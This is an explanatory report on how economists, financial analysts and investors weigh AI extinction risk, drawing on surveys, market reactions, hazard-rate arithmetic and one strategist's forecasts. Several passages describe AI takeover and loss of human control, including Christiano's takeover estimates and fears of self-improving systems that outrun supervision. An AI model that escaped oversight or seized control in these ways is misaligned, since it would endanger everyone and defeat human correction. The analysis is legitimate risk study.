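# Do economists, financial analysts and investors take existential risk from AI seriously?

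## The question and the professions involved

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes human extinction or another equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers who build AI systems put the chance at 10% or more. For years such forecasts circulated mainly among researchers and technology executives. In September 2026 they reached a mass audience, including the economists, analysts and investors who forecast the economy and price uncertain outcomes for a living. It is hard to find out what these professionals think, because much of what they say and do would be the same whether or not they believed the forecasts.

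### The warnings of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. In a post on X, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, AI smarter than the smartest people. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

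The number was Hubinger's own estimate, not the company's, as Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* pointed out, and he rated the risk from existing models as low. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon similarly told CNN that today's models cannot outsmart people well enough to wipe them out, but that he feared systems that improve themselves faster than anyone can supervise.

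All this reached investors because of its timing. Anthropic was weeks away from an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, which could value it at $2 trillion, and Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits 'We Do Not Yet Have A Plan'*, a markets story from Stocktwits, a network for small investors, reported Hubinger's figure alongside the expected valuation. It also quoted the billionaire investor Bill Ackman's one-word reaction, "concerning".

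Some readers suspected that the warnings were advertising. Ghaffary reported in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that people have often dismissed such predictions as a way for technology leaders to promote their products or invite regulation that suits them. Coxon's finances make this less likely in his case. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, and in November he pledged to donate his equity, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, so he cannot offer the same evidence of good faith.

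By the following weekend, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly supported slower development. On Monday an index of semiconductor shares fell 5.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown*, a Wall Street Journal story, while Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each rose 2% or more and the S&P 500 index of large US companies slipped 0.5%. The reporters saw investors moving from companies that sell chips to companies that buy them. On this account, traders were working out who would earn less if data centre construction slowed, a question about profits that assumes the world carries on. Oil was at about $106 a barrel and the yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5% the same day, which could also have moved shares, so this one session is weak evidence of how traders saw the calls for a slowdown.

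### Outcomes, dates and hazard rates

Existential catastrophes include human extinction and the permanent loss of human control over the future. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm that humanity would survive. Forecasting studies often set the threshold at the death of 10% of humanity, or more than 800 million people, which would be the worst disaster in recorded history but would leave over seven billion alive.

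In finance, a tail risk is an outcome with a low probability and a very large loss, such as a market crash. The name comes from the thin ends of a probability curve. Risk managers commonly look at the worst 5% or 1% of outcomes. Hubinger's figure is too high to count as a tail risk by that standard, at least over a decade, so a strategist who classes extinction as a tail risk has already judged it to be unlikely.

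Researchers use p(doom) as shorthand for a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The estimates in that article range from 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", from Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, gives 10% to 20% and calls any such number a wild guess. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, often appears in the same lists at 25%, but his figure was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Duncan Weldon gave economists the narrowest definition in Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), where he explained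 p(doom) as the chance of an extinction-level event.

One person's estimates can vary as much as those of a whole list of people, depending on the outcome in question. Paul Christiano is a safety researcher who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in the week of Coxon's resignation. In 2023, before either appointment, he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human values end up governing the world. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future in the same period. The 46% was the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for extinction by other routes, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other lasting mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia. A journalist could have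 quoted 20%, 22% or 46% as his p(doom). Christiano asked readers to treat all his figures as having half a significant figure.

The estimates also depend on conditions. Christiano's 22% included a 15% chance of a takeover by systems that humans themselves build, which he thought would rise to roughly 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he again spoke of something like a coin flip, this time if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he hoped the real probability was much lower. He spoke of "high risk" over the next three years and "meaningful risk" over the next six to twelve months, without giving a number for either. Headlines usually omit such qualifications. Christiano said on a podcast that there was perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of a takeover with many or most humans dead,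 and Al-Sibai reported this under the headline *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*.

To compare forecasts with different dates, economists use the hazard rate: the probability of extinction in a given year, provided that it has not yet happened. Take a constant rate of 1%. Humanity then survives any one year with probability 0.99, and thirty years in a row with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself thirty times, which is about 0.74. The chance of extinction at some point in the thirty years is the remainder, about 26%. Simply adding up thirty lots of 1% gives 30%, which is too high, because a species that has died out in year ten runs no further risk in year eleven. For a constant rate *h* over *T* years the formula is:

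P(extinction within *T* years) = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

The same 1% annual risk compounds to just under 10% over a decade and 63% over a century. Under the formula, Hubinger's 10% within a decade is equivalent to slightly more than 1% a year.

The rate need not be constant, though, and neither Hubinger nor Coxon thinks it is, since both see little danger in present models. A rate of zero for five years, followed by 2.1% in each of the next five, also gives 10% for the decade. For someone who makes a four-year loan, the chance that nobody is left to repay or collect it is about 4% with the constant rate and zero with the delayed one.

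### Who the professionals are and what they produce

"Economists and investors" covers people with quite different jobs.

| Profession | What employers or clients pay for | Usual horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Academic macroeconomists | Research papers on growth, prices and employment | Decades; in growth theory, centuries |
| Central-bank economists | Forecasts of inflation and output for the officials who set interest rates; reports on threats to the financial system | Two to three years |
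| Sell-side analysts, at banks and brokers that publish research and also earn fees from trading and share sales | Profit forecasts, price targets, advice to buy or sell a share | About twelve months |
| Independent research firms, which sell research by subscription and underwrite no securities | Economic and market forecasts, with advice on what to own | Months to a few years |
| Credit raters | Grades for how likely a borrower is to repay, usually for a fee from the borrower | The life of the debt |
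| The buy side: funds and other institutions that invest money | Returns, which clients often compare with a market index | A quarter or a year for performance; decades for pensions |
| Venture capitalists | Gains from stakes in young private companies | About ten years, the usual life of a fund |
| Insurers | Promises to pay for particular losses | One year for most property and liability policies |

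The horizons matter because they determine how much of the risk each profession has to consider. If an analyst accepts Hubinger's 10% estimate and spreads it evenly over ten years, the chance of extinction within the period of a twelve-month price target is about 1%. Ordinary errors in forecasting a company's profits are many times larger than that. If the analyst thinks the danger starts in five years, none of the risk falls within those twelve months. A venture capitalist with a ten-year fund faces the whole 10%.

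Most of these products also can't easily account for an event that strikes everyone at once. A credit rating ranks borrowers against each other, and extinction wouldn't change the ranking. A fund manager whose clients compare returns with an index wouldn't fall behind the index. Insurers can price fire risk because only some houses burn, while the owners of the others keep paying premiums. Academic macroeconomists have the most freedom, since they can make human survival a variable in a model and nobody expects the result to help with next quarter's decisions.

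The September coverage includes examples of financial analysts' ordinary work. At an investor conference in the week of Coxon's resignation, Jim Schneider, a technology analyst at Goldman Sachs, asked whether shares that benefit from shortages of memory chips and optical parts would keep rising in the second half of the year. After the weekend's calls for restraint, Art Hogan, chief market strategist at the brokerage B. Riley Wealth, expected volatility but eventually a better outcome for safety. He also doubted that the developers would abandon the hundreds of billions they had invested. Both men were answering questions their clients ask, so we can infer little from their remarks about their views on human extinction.

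### Five senses of "taking it seriously"

Taking a forecast of extinction seriously can mean assigning a probability to it, publishing on it, building it into a model, factoring it into asset prices, or acting on it. People can do one without the others. A pension-fund manager might privately put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 10%, never mention it to a client, use a model of returns that leaves it out, and hold the same shares as other managers.

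Assigning a probability is the easiest of the five, since a respondent only has to enter a number in a survey form and nothing else in her work has to change. Surveys are the only direct evidence of what people in these professions believe, but they are weak evidence of how firmly anyone believes it. Christiano's 20% and 46% show how much an answer can depend on the wording of the question.

People who publish on extinction risk put their name and reputation behind a view, or at least behind the choice of subject, but they don't have to give a probability. Weldon's column appeared on 25 September on the site of a University of Chicago centre that regularly polls prominent economists. He introduced the extinction forecasts and allowed that cynics could see why AI companies might talk up their technology before selling shares. He then turned to risks that he thought mattered "whether one takes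 this scenario seriously or not": overvalued shares, the concentration of the boom in a few companies, and circular financing. He gave no estimate of whether the forecasts were right. Silence is even harder to interpret, because an analyst who never writes about extinction may find the idea absurd, or plausible but of no use to a client.

Economists' professional work may not show how likely they think the risk is. An economist may put a 1% hazard rate into a growth model and calculate how much extra income would compensate for it, without believing in 1% or any other figure. The result is conditional, in the form "if the hazard is this high and people value survival this much, then slow down". Such a paper is good evidence that its author thinks the question deserves formal treatment. Conversely, a central-bank economist who privately worries about AI has no reason to include extinction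 in a two-year inflation forecast.

A belief in extinction affects an asset's price only if it changes how much people offer for the asset, and it may not. Anthropic went public on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*), and its shares opened 17% above the offer price. *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), an opinion piece in The Business Times, called this both perverse and sensible. Buyers gain if the fears are overblown, and if the fears are right, their money would have been worthless anyway. The argument is sound for someone who cannot influence the outcome and is choosing only between investments. It leaves out the option of saving less and spending the money while there is time. If enough people did that, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings, so economists who look for signs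 of such beliefs examine interest rates as well as shares.

Acting on a belief should be the most telling of the five, because it requires giving something up, but people with opposite beliefs can take the same action. In Channel 4 News' *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, Paul Kedrosky, a partner at the investment firm MK Ventures, compared buying Anthropic's shares to catching the "last plane out of Saigon". He said buyers wanted to make some money before something worse happened, whether to computer security, to their jobs or to the world. He was half joking, and this is one investor's impression of other investors. But if he is right about even some of them, fear was a reason to buy, so a purchase alone doesn't show whether the buyer was frightened or unconcerned. Coxon's resignation is easier to interpret, because he gave up shares he would have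 owned two months later. Among financial contracts, an insurance policy is the closest to being this clear, because the insurer has to state in writing which losses from AI it will pay for, and at what premium.

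## Surveys of economists, forecasters and executives

The most detailed recent survey of economists' views on AI reports no estimate of the chance of extinction. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts of the US economy from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in scored tournaments. The team came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, several universities and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. They gathered the answers between October 2025 and February 2026, at least six months before the September warnings.

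### What economists forecast

Respondents first divided 100% among three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can review academic literature as well as a good PhD student and handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Under moderate progress, it can do nearly all five-day programming jobs, robotaxis can drive anywhere people can, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells. Under rapid progress, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, writes books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. A skill counted only if AI could use it as cheaply and reliably as a person. Karger and colleagues also reminded respondents that regulation or social norms could delay the use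 of AI.

On average, economists put the probability of moderate progress at 47.4% and of rapid progress at 14.0%. Superforecasters thought rapid progress slightly less likely (12.6%) and the public slightly more likely (18.1%). Respondents then forecast the economy, both with their uncertainty about AI included and on the assumption that each scenario had come true. The table gives the economists' answers, with averages for the probabilities and medians for the other figures. The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

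| Economists' forecasts for the US | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2030 | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Participation rate, start of 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Participation rate, start of 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |

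The forecasts for rapid progress are surprisingly moderate. They describe large changes, but the US has seen something like most of them before. In this scenario, machines outperform people at most tasks by 2030. Twenty years later, the economy would be growing at 3.5% a year, a little slower than it did between 1951 and 1973. Labor force participation would have fallen by seven percentage points, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that, about 10 million jobs, to AI. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of all wealth, the highest share since the late 1930s. Unemployment would be 6%, and average life satisfaction would be 6.5 on a scale of 0 to 10, compared with 6.7 today.

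Karger and colleagues tested a version of the idea that economists are calm because they don't expect AI to become very capable. They split the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into three sources. About 84% was each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% was disagreement over what AI would do to the economy within a given scenario, and only 0.3% was disagreement over which scenario would occur. So an economist who came to expect rapid progress would probably not change her growth forecast much, though these data don't show whether she would change her estimate of extinction. The rapid scenario also doesn't go as far as what Coxon and Hubinger fear. It describes machines that are better than people at most things, and Karger and colleagues concede that it may not capture the most extreme expectations in the industry.

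Investors have learned about the study mostly through newsletters and the press. In *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, Swedroe told readers to expect "neither the techno-utopia nor the apocalypse" they had been reading about, and by "apocalypse" he meant mass unemployment. He also wrote that 61% of economists expect moderate or rapid progress, but 61.4% is the probability that the average economist gave to those two scenarios combined. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, quoted a New York Times remark that economists "are starting to take seriously" the possibility of disruption to the job market. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* also used "apocalypse" to mean job losses. An investor who reads that experts have examined the AI apocalypse and found it unlikely could easily conclude that they had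 considered human extinction.

### Traces of extinction in the answers

Karger and colleagues did allow for extinction in their instructions for several questions, including those about wealth inequality and life satisfaction. They told respondents to enter zero if they believed the question would become invalid, "for example, if humans go extinct". Respondents gave a low, a middle and a high forecast for wealth inequality, from which we can infer a little about their views.

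The low forecast was a 10th percentile, meaning the respondent saw a one-in-ten chance that the true figure would fall below it. Anyone who put the chance of extinction by the start of 2030 above 10% should therefore have entered zero. At least three-quarters of the economists entered 65% or more, so unless they overlooked the instruction, they put that chance below 10%. This is a minor finding, because the same was true of at least three-quarters of the AI specialists. Hubinger could have given a similar answer, since he sees little danger in present models.

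The longer-range forecasts reveal even less about how economists see extinction risk. The median economist expected the richest tenth to own 75% of US wealth in 2050, which implies only that at least half of the economists thought extinction by then less likely than not. An economist who put the probability at 40% could have given the same forecast.

Growth forecasts are slightly more sensitive to extinction risk, but not enough to show whether an economist believes in it. An economist who gives extinction by 2050 a 10% chance might otherwise agree with the median economist, expecting growth of 2.5% if humanity survives, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 5%. Extinction takes up 10 of the 50 percentage points of probability below her overall median, so the other 40 come from the 90 points in which humanity survives. She therefore reports the 44th percentile of her forecast for those surviving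 worlds instead of the 50th. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve, this lowers her forecast from 2.5% to about 2.2%. The middle half of the economists ranged from 2.0% to 3.0%, so a reader could not tell her forecast from that of a colleague who thinks the risk is zero but is slightly more pessimistic about productivity.

Karger and colleagues pooled the growth forecasts by fitting a bell curve to each person's low, middle and high figures. A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't represent the belief that growth will be about 2.5% but with a separate chance that there will be no economy at all.

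Extreme outcomes under rapid AI progress were among the most common themes in the economists' written comments about growth, and some comments mentioned existential risk by name. One economist worried that humanity could lose control of AI or of global stability, with wars or biological weapons destroying most of civilisation and "thus reducing GDP growth to 0". In the data, a forecast of zero growth given for that reason can't be distinguished from a forecast of stagnation. Some of the questions had mentioned extinction, so the comments weren't entirely unprompted. Still, they show that at least some economists consider existential risk when they have space to write, although this study gave them no way to quantify it.

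### AI researchers and superforecasters

AI researchers have answered the question that Karger and colleagues left out, giving a median 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI will be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The estimate comes from a late 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences. In that survey, 2,778 people responded, about 15% of those contacted. Karger and colleagues cite the same survey for its median forecast that AI will outperform humans at all tasks by 2047.

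All figures of this kind may depend partly on how the question was worded. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others for the chance that humans would be unable to control advanced AI and that this would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. The second scenario is only one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, and chance may explain part of the gap, but describing how the disaster might happen seems to have made it easier to imagine and so raised the estimates. An economist who answered 5% to the first version and an AI researcher who answered 10% to the second might not disagree.

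The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts the same questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which makes their forecasts easier to compare. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants first forecast alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and could revise their forecasts. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

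| Median forecast for 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Both groups thought a catastrophe would most likely leave survivors. The specialists put the risk of catastrophe at 12% and the risk of extinction at 3%, so a headline that gives 12% as the risk of extinction overstates their estimate fourfold. The 3% is itself low by the standards of September 2026. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, it comes to about 0.04% a year, less than a twenty-fifth of the annual rate that Hubinger's estimate implies.

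Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between specialists and superforecasters. The superforecasters' better record and lack of an AI career to protect are reasons to favor their view. But that record comes mostly from geopolitical questions that resolved within a year or so, where base rates are a good guide, and no superforecaster has been scored on a forecast of extinction.

The institute has since checked the tournament's short-range forecasts and found that superforecasters and AI specialists both underestimated progress on tests of AI, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists 8.6%, but AI reached it in July 2025. These results weaken any low estimate of extinction risk that relied on AI improving slowly. A superforecaster who still holds to 0.38%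 now needs another reason, such as confidence that people will keep capable systems under control.

The errors show that forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, but this doesn't mean the specialists were right about extinction. Most of the disagreement was about what capable AI will do to humanity, and the errors are much weaker evidence about that. Across all the topics the institute could score, neither group was clearly more accurate, and people who saw a large risk from AI did about as well as people who saw a small one.

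A newer survey asked AI researchers what they want done about the risk, and more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). It is hard to infer from this how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who puts the chance at 1% could well want to slow down, given what is at stake, and so could one who thinks extinction is impossible but worries about jobs or cybersecurity.

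### Fund managers and chief executives

Regular polls of economists and fund managers have treated AI mainly in terms of growth, jobs and share prices. The University of Chicago's Clark Center asks its panel of economists whether they agree with short statements. In 2025 it asked whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much. Weldon's column for the Clark Center Forum cited a poll question about how worrying the scale of AI investment is for the economy. Such polls can show which way economists lean, but "agree" and "uncertain" don't convert into probabilities. The centre also runs a panel of finance professors and, with the Financial Times, a survey of macroeconomists that focuses on growth, inflation and interest rates.

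Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers includes a question about the biggest tail risk. In October and November 2025, the most common answer was a bubble in AI shares. The question favours such answers because it is about risks to markets, and because managers can act on a bubble by selling shares. Each manager also picks only one risk, so a manager who gives a crash a 30% chance and extinction a 5% chance will pick the crash, and the 5% won't appear in the published results. The results therefore show which danger managers are watching most closely, but not how likely they think it is that AI will kill everyone.

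Chief executives were asked more directly at a Yale University summit in June 2023, where 119 of them answered a question on whether AI could destroy humanity. Thirty-four per cent said that it could within ten years, 8% that it could within five, and 58% that it could never happen and that they weren't worried. The 42% who said it could attracted a good deal of press coverage, but their answers don't show how likely they thought it was. "Could" includes everything from a remote possibility to near certainty, so an executive who put the probability at 0.1% could honestly have said yes. The subject was also fresh in the respondents' minds, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI about two weeks earlier. The executives were guests at one event, not a representative sample of business leaders, and few of them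 forecast economies or price assets for a living.

The American public gave a similar kind of answer three years later, in a poll taken the week after Coxon's resignation. A majority thought that AI could destroy humanity, and about two-thirds of respondents warned of a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). "Moderate" has no agreed value, so one respondent may have meant 1% and another 40%. Comparing this poll with the economists' calm forecasts doesn't show that economists worry less than everyone else, because the public gave an opinion about extinction and the economists gave numbers about growth.

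None of these results is a fund manager's or an analyst's own estimate of the chance of extinction. Surveys could easily ask them for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2050 and allow answers below 1%. It would also help to ask the same people about a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, since some may regard extinction as absurd but the smaller catastrophe as an ordinary, if horrible, tail risk.

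### Who answers, and what the medians hide

Few of the people invited to such surveys take part. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI specialists, of whom 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. It took eight hours on average, and they paid the experts $100 an hour. They removed 26 respondents who didn't meet their criteria. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, calls the 69 economists who remained "leading economists". Of these, 43 were specialists in growth and technology and 24 in the economics of AI. Only two came from the team's group of famous economists, drawn from Nobel laureates, citation rankings and the Clark Center's panel. Compared with the economists invited, the respondents were younger, more likely to be European, and had published less in the top journals.

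Karger and colleagues gave more weight to respondents from under-represented continents and experience levels, which made little difference to the results. Reweighting cannot correct for interest in the subject, however. Economists who spend a working day forecasting the effects of AI probably think about it more than those who decline the invitation. The sample is therefore probably biased towards people who think AI matters, though they may have studied the warnings and rejected them.

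In February and early March 2026 the institute also put a shorter version of the survey to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it questions every month. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, against 10% in the main study. The panel's economists may have been more enthusiastic about AI, or the models released that winter may have changed people's minds. Both groups of economists still forecast similar growth under rapid progress, 3.0% and 3.3% a year to 2030. Computer scientists on the panel expected more disruption than its economists. At least a quarter of the computer scientists thought that under rapid progress no more than 30% of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, while at least three-quarters of the economists forecast 47% or more. Each group had just over 50 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between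 the professions is large.

Respondents entered their forecasts next to a chart of historical data, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have anchored the forecasts to past values. The effect could be considerable in the rapid-progress scenario, because the scenario has no precedent and the chart shows a growth rate that has stayed within a few percentage points for decades. In *Groupthink*, the blogger thinkingaides trusted the study's arithmetic but objected that the team had calibrated the scenarios too optimistically. If so, respondents may have given rapid progress a low probability because the scenario required so much by 2030, including capable robots, and not because they doubted that AI would soon be powerful.

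The habit of reporting medians can hide forecasts of faster growth. In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investing newsletter, Klement wrote that apart from AI industry insiders "nobody" in the study expects growth of more than 4% a year, even with rapid progress. He was reading the median from a chart, and at least a quarter of the economists gave 4.5% or more as their best guess. He also suspected the AI specialists of talking up their own business. That may be true, but it can't explain why some economists agreed with them.

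The distortion is much worse for extinction, because the answers range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. In the AI Impacts survey, the median answer to the question about extinction or a similar loss of human power was 5%, and the mean was about 16%. Suppose a hundred economists answered the same question, and sixty said 1%, thirty said 10% and ten said 90%. The median would be 1%, and a newspaper could truthfully report that the typical economist sees almost no danger. The mean would be 12.6%, higher than the threshold that made Hubinger's estimate front-page news. Readers couldn't tell from either figure that one economist in ten had said 90%.

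## What research firms, analysts and investors say in public

No survey has asked analysts or fund managers for a probability of extinction, but one investment strategist has been publishing his own for ten years. Peter Berezin, a former Goldman Sachs economist, is chief strategist at BCA Research, an independent firm in Montreal that sells advice on shares, bonds and currencies. In *Doomsday Risk*, published in September 2016, he called human extinction "the mother of all tail risks" and estimated a 50% chance of it by 2290 and a 95% chance by 2710. By 2023 he was far more pessimistic. BCA Research's *ChatGPT And The Curse Of The Second Law* put the chance that AI wipes out humanity by mid-century at more than 50%. In May 2026, in *Boom Before Doom*, Berezin warned again that AI may end humanity, and told clients that this was a reason to be optimistic about AI as an investment.

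### Dating the end of the world

Berezin based the 2016 dates on the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter devised in the 1970s and the philosopher John Leslie developed, and not on any assessment of AI. *The odds of human extinction, “mother of all tail risks”* (Wigglesworth, 2016) reported that hostile AI was one danger on a list that also included meteor strikes, exploding stars, climate change and nuclear war, and that Berezin admitted that putting probabilities on any of them was "a mug's game".

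About 100 billion people have been born so far. The argument assumes that you are equally likely to be any of the humans who will ever live. That gives a 50% chance that you are in the second half of them, which would make the final total less than 200 billion, and a 95% chance that you are not in the first twentieth, which would make it less than 2 trillion. To turn these totals into dates, Berezin assumed that women would soon average three children each and continue to do so. The number of people ever born would then double by 2290 and reach twenty times its present level by 2710.

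Berezin (2021), in *Life, Death, And Finance In The Cosmic Multiverse*, explained the logic with two urns. One holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You draw a ball without knowing which urn it comes from, and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so you can be 99.999% sure that you drew from the small urn. Now replace the urns with two possible futures, one in which 200 billion humans ever live and one in which 200 trillion do, and replace the ball with your own place in the order of births, about 100 billionth:

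P(your rank, if 200 billion) ÷ P(your rank, if 200 trillion) = (1 ÷ 200 billion) ÷ (1 ÷ 200 trillion) = 1,000

If you thought the two futures equally likely beforehand, you should now think the smaller one 1,000 times more likely. Berezin's own example uses 200 billion and 200 quadrillion, which raises the factor to a million. But the result depends equally on the starting odds. In the first example, someone who began by thinking the larger future 1,000 times more likely would now think the two equally likely.

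The usual objection to the doomsday argument is that your existence is evidence too, an idea philosophers call the self-indication assumption. If 200 trillion people ever live rather than 200 billion, there are a thousand times as many chances for you to be one of them, so you should favour the larger total by 1,000 to 1 before you consider your birth rank. Taking the rank into account then brings you back to even odds. But as Nick Bostrom pointed out, anyone who accepts the assumption should be almost certain, before making any observations, of any theory that implies an enormous number of observers. Philosophers have not settled whether this is worse than accepting the doomsday argument.

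A more practical problem is that the dates depend heavily on birth rates. In 2021 Berezin assumed two children per woman instead of three, which moved the even-odds date from 2290 to 2790. If the birth rate settled at 1.5 children per woman, each generation would be smaller than the last, and fewer than 20 billion more people would ever be born, too few to double the number born so far. It is also unclear who counts as human. Berezin suggested in 2016 that cloning and uploaded minds could greatly increase the number of "near-human beings", which would bring doomsday forward only if they count.

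He also pointed to the lack of any sign of alien civilisations, even though one that travelled at 1% of the speed of light could settle the whole Milky Way within 10 million years. The economist Robin Hanson's explanation is a "Great Filter", a step that almost no form of life gets past. That step may lie ahead of us, but it could equally lie far behind us, for instance if life hardly ever begins. AI is also a poor candidate for the filter, because a machine that destroyed its makers could itself spread through the galaxy, and we see no sign of that either.

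Even if the doomsday argument is sound, it gives little support to the 2023 forecast. Under it, the chance that humanity ends within the next *m* billion births is *m* ÷ (100 + *m*). At about 130 million births a year, some 3.5 billion people will be born between 2023 and 2050, so the chance is a little over 3%. To reach more than 50%, Berezin needed reasons to think AI especially dangerous.

### The case against AI

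Berezin thought economists were making the same mistake investors had made in the first weeks of Covid, when they failed to see how fast cases would multiply under exponential growth. He wrote that economists were projecting AI's future abilities in a straight line from its current ones.

Benzinga's *An Era Of Massive Growth Or Extinction?* reported Berezin's reasons for expecting the worst. An AI system needs a goal, which ChatGPT's users supply with each request. AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model work through a task on its own, can take on much more open-ended goals, and somebody had already told it to destroy the world. Berezin combined this with the second law of thermodynamics, which he took to mean that destruction is easier than creation. He also doubted that a very intelligent machine would notice a disaster in time to prevent it, drawing on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational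 irreducibility, that what many complex systems will do can be found only by running them step by step. If so, even a superintelligence might not be able to predict its own actions.

These are reasons for concern, but they don't establish a probability. Under the second law, disorder increases in a closed system, but the Earth isn't one because it receives energy from the sun. The law helps explain why one attacker can do so much damage, but not how often the defenders will fail. Irreducibility also applies to a hostile AI, whose plans could go wrong in ways it had not foreseen. Berezin's figure of more than 50% is therefore a judgement. Spread evenly over the 27 years to 2050, a 50% risk is about 2.5% a year, more than twice the rate implied by Hubinger's estimate.

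### Only the survivors notice

BCA Research concluded from this grim forecast that everyone who read the report would probably live well beyond 100 and should plan for retirement accordingly.

The explanation is in the 2021 report, where Berezin argued that modern physics points to a multiverse in which everything that can happen does happen somewhere. He relied partly on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each on its own branch of reality. On this view, there are a great many copies of you, and those whose experiences have been identical so far cannot tell which copy they are. Some will die in the next plane crash or pandemic, but the dead notice nothing, so only the survivors can look back on the danger, and each will feel remarkably lucky. With enough copies, some survive anything, so it will seem to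 you that you never die.

Berezin applied the same reasoning to whole civilisations. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, did not pass the warning to his superiors. On other branches he did, and you are probably not alive there. In *AI Risks and Opportunities*, an interview about the 2023 report, Berezin discussed how this "cosmic selection bias" may blind people to existential risks, because survivors always look back on a history in which humanity survived.

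*Boom Before Doom* combines the two arguments. It argues that being alive at the start of the AI age suggests that AI will lead to human extinction, with few people born after you. But you will be conscious only in timelines where the world survives, and Berezin thinks AI could be as transformative in those timelines as the Industrial Revolution was.

Physicists disagree about many-worlds, and no experiment so far can tell it apart from its main rivals. *Forever and Again* discusses the practical consequences of quantum immortality but acknowledges large uncertainty about whether it is real.

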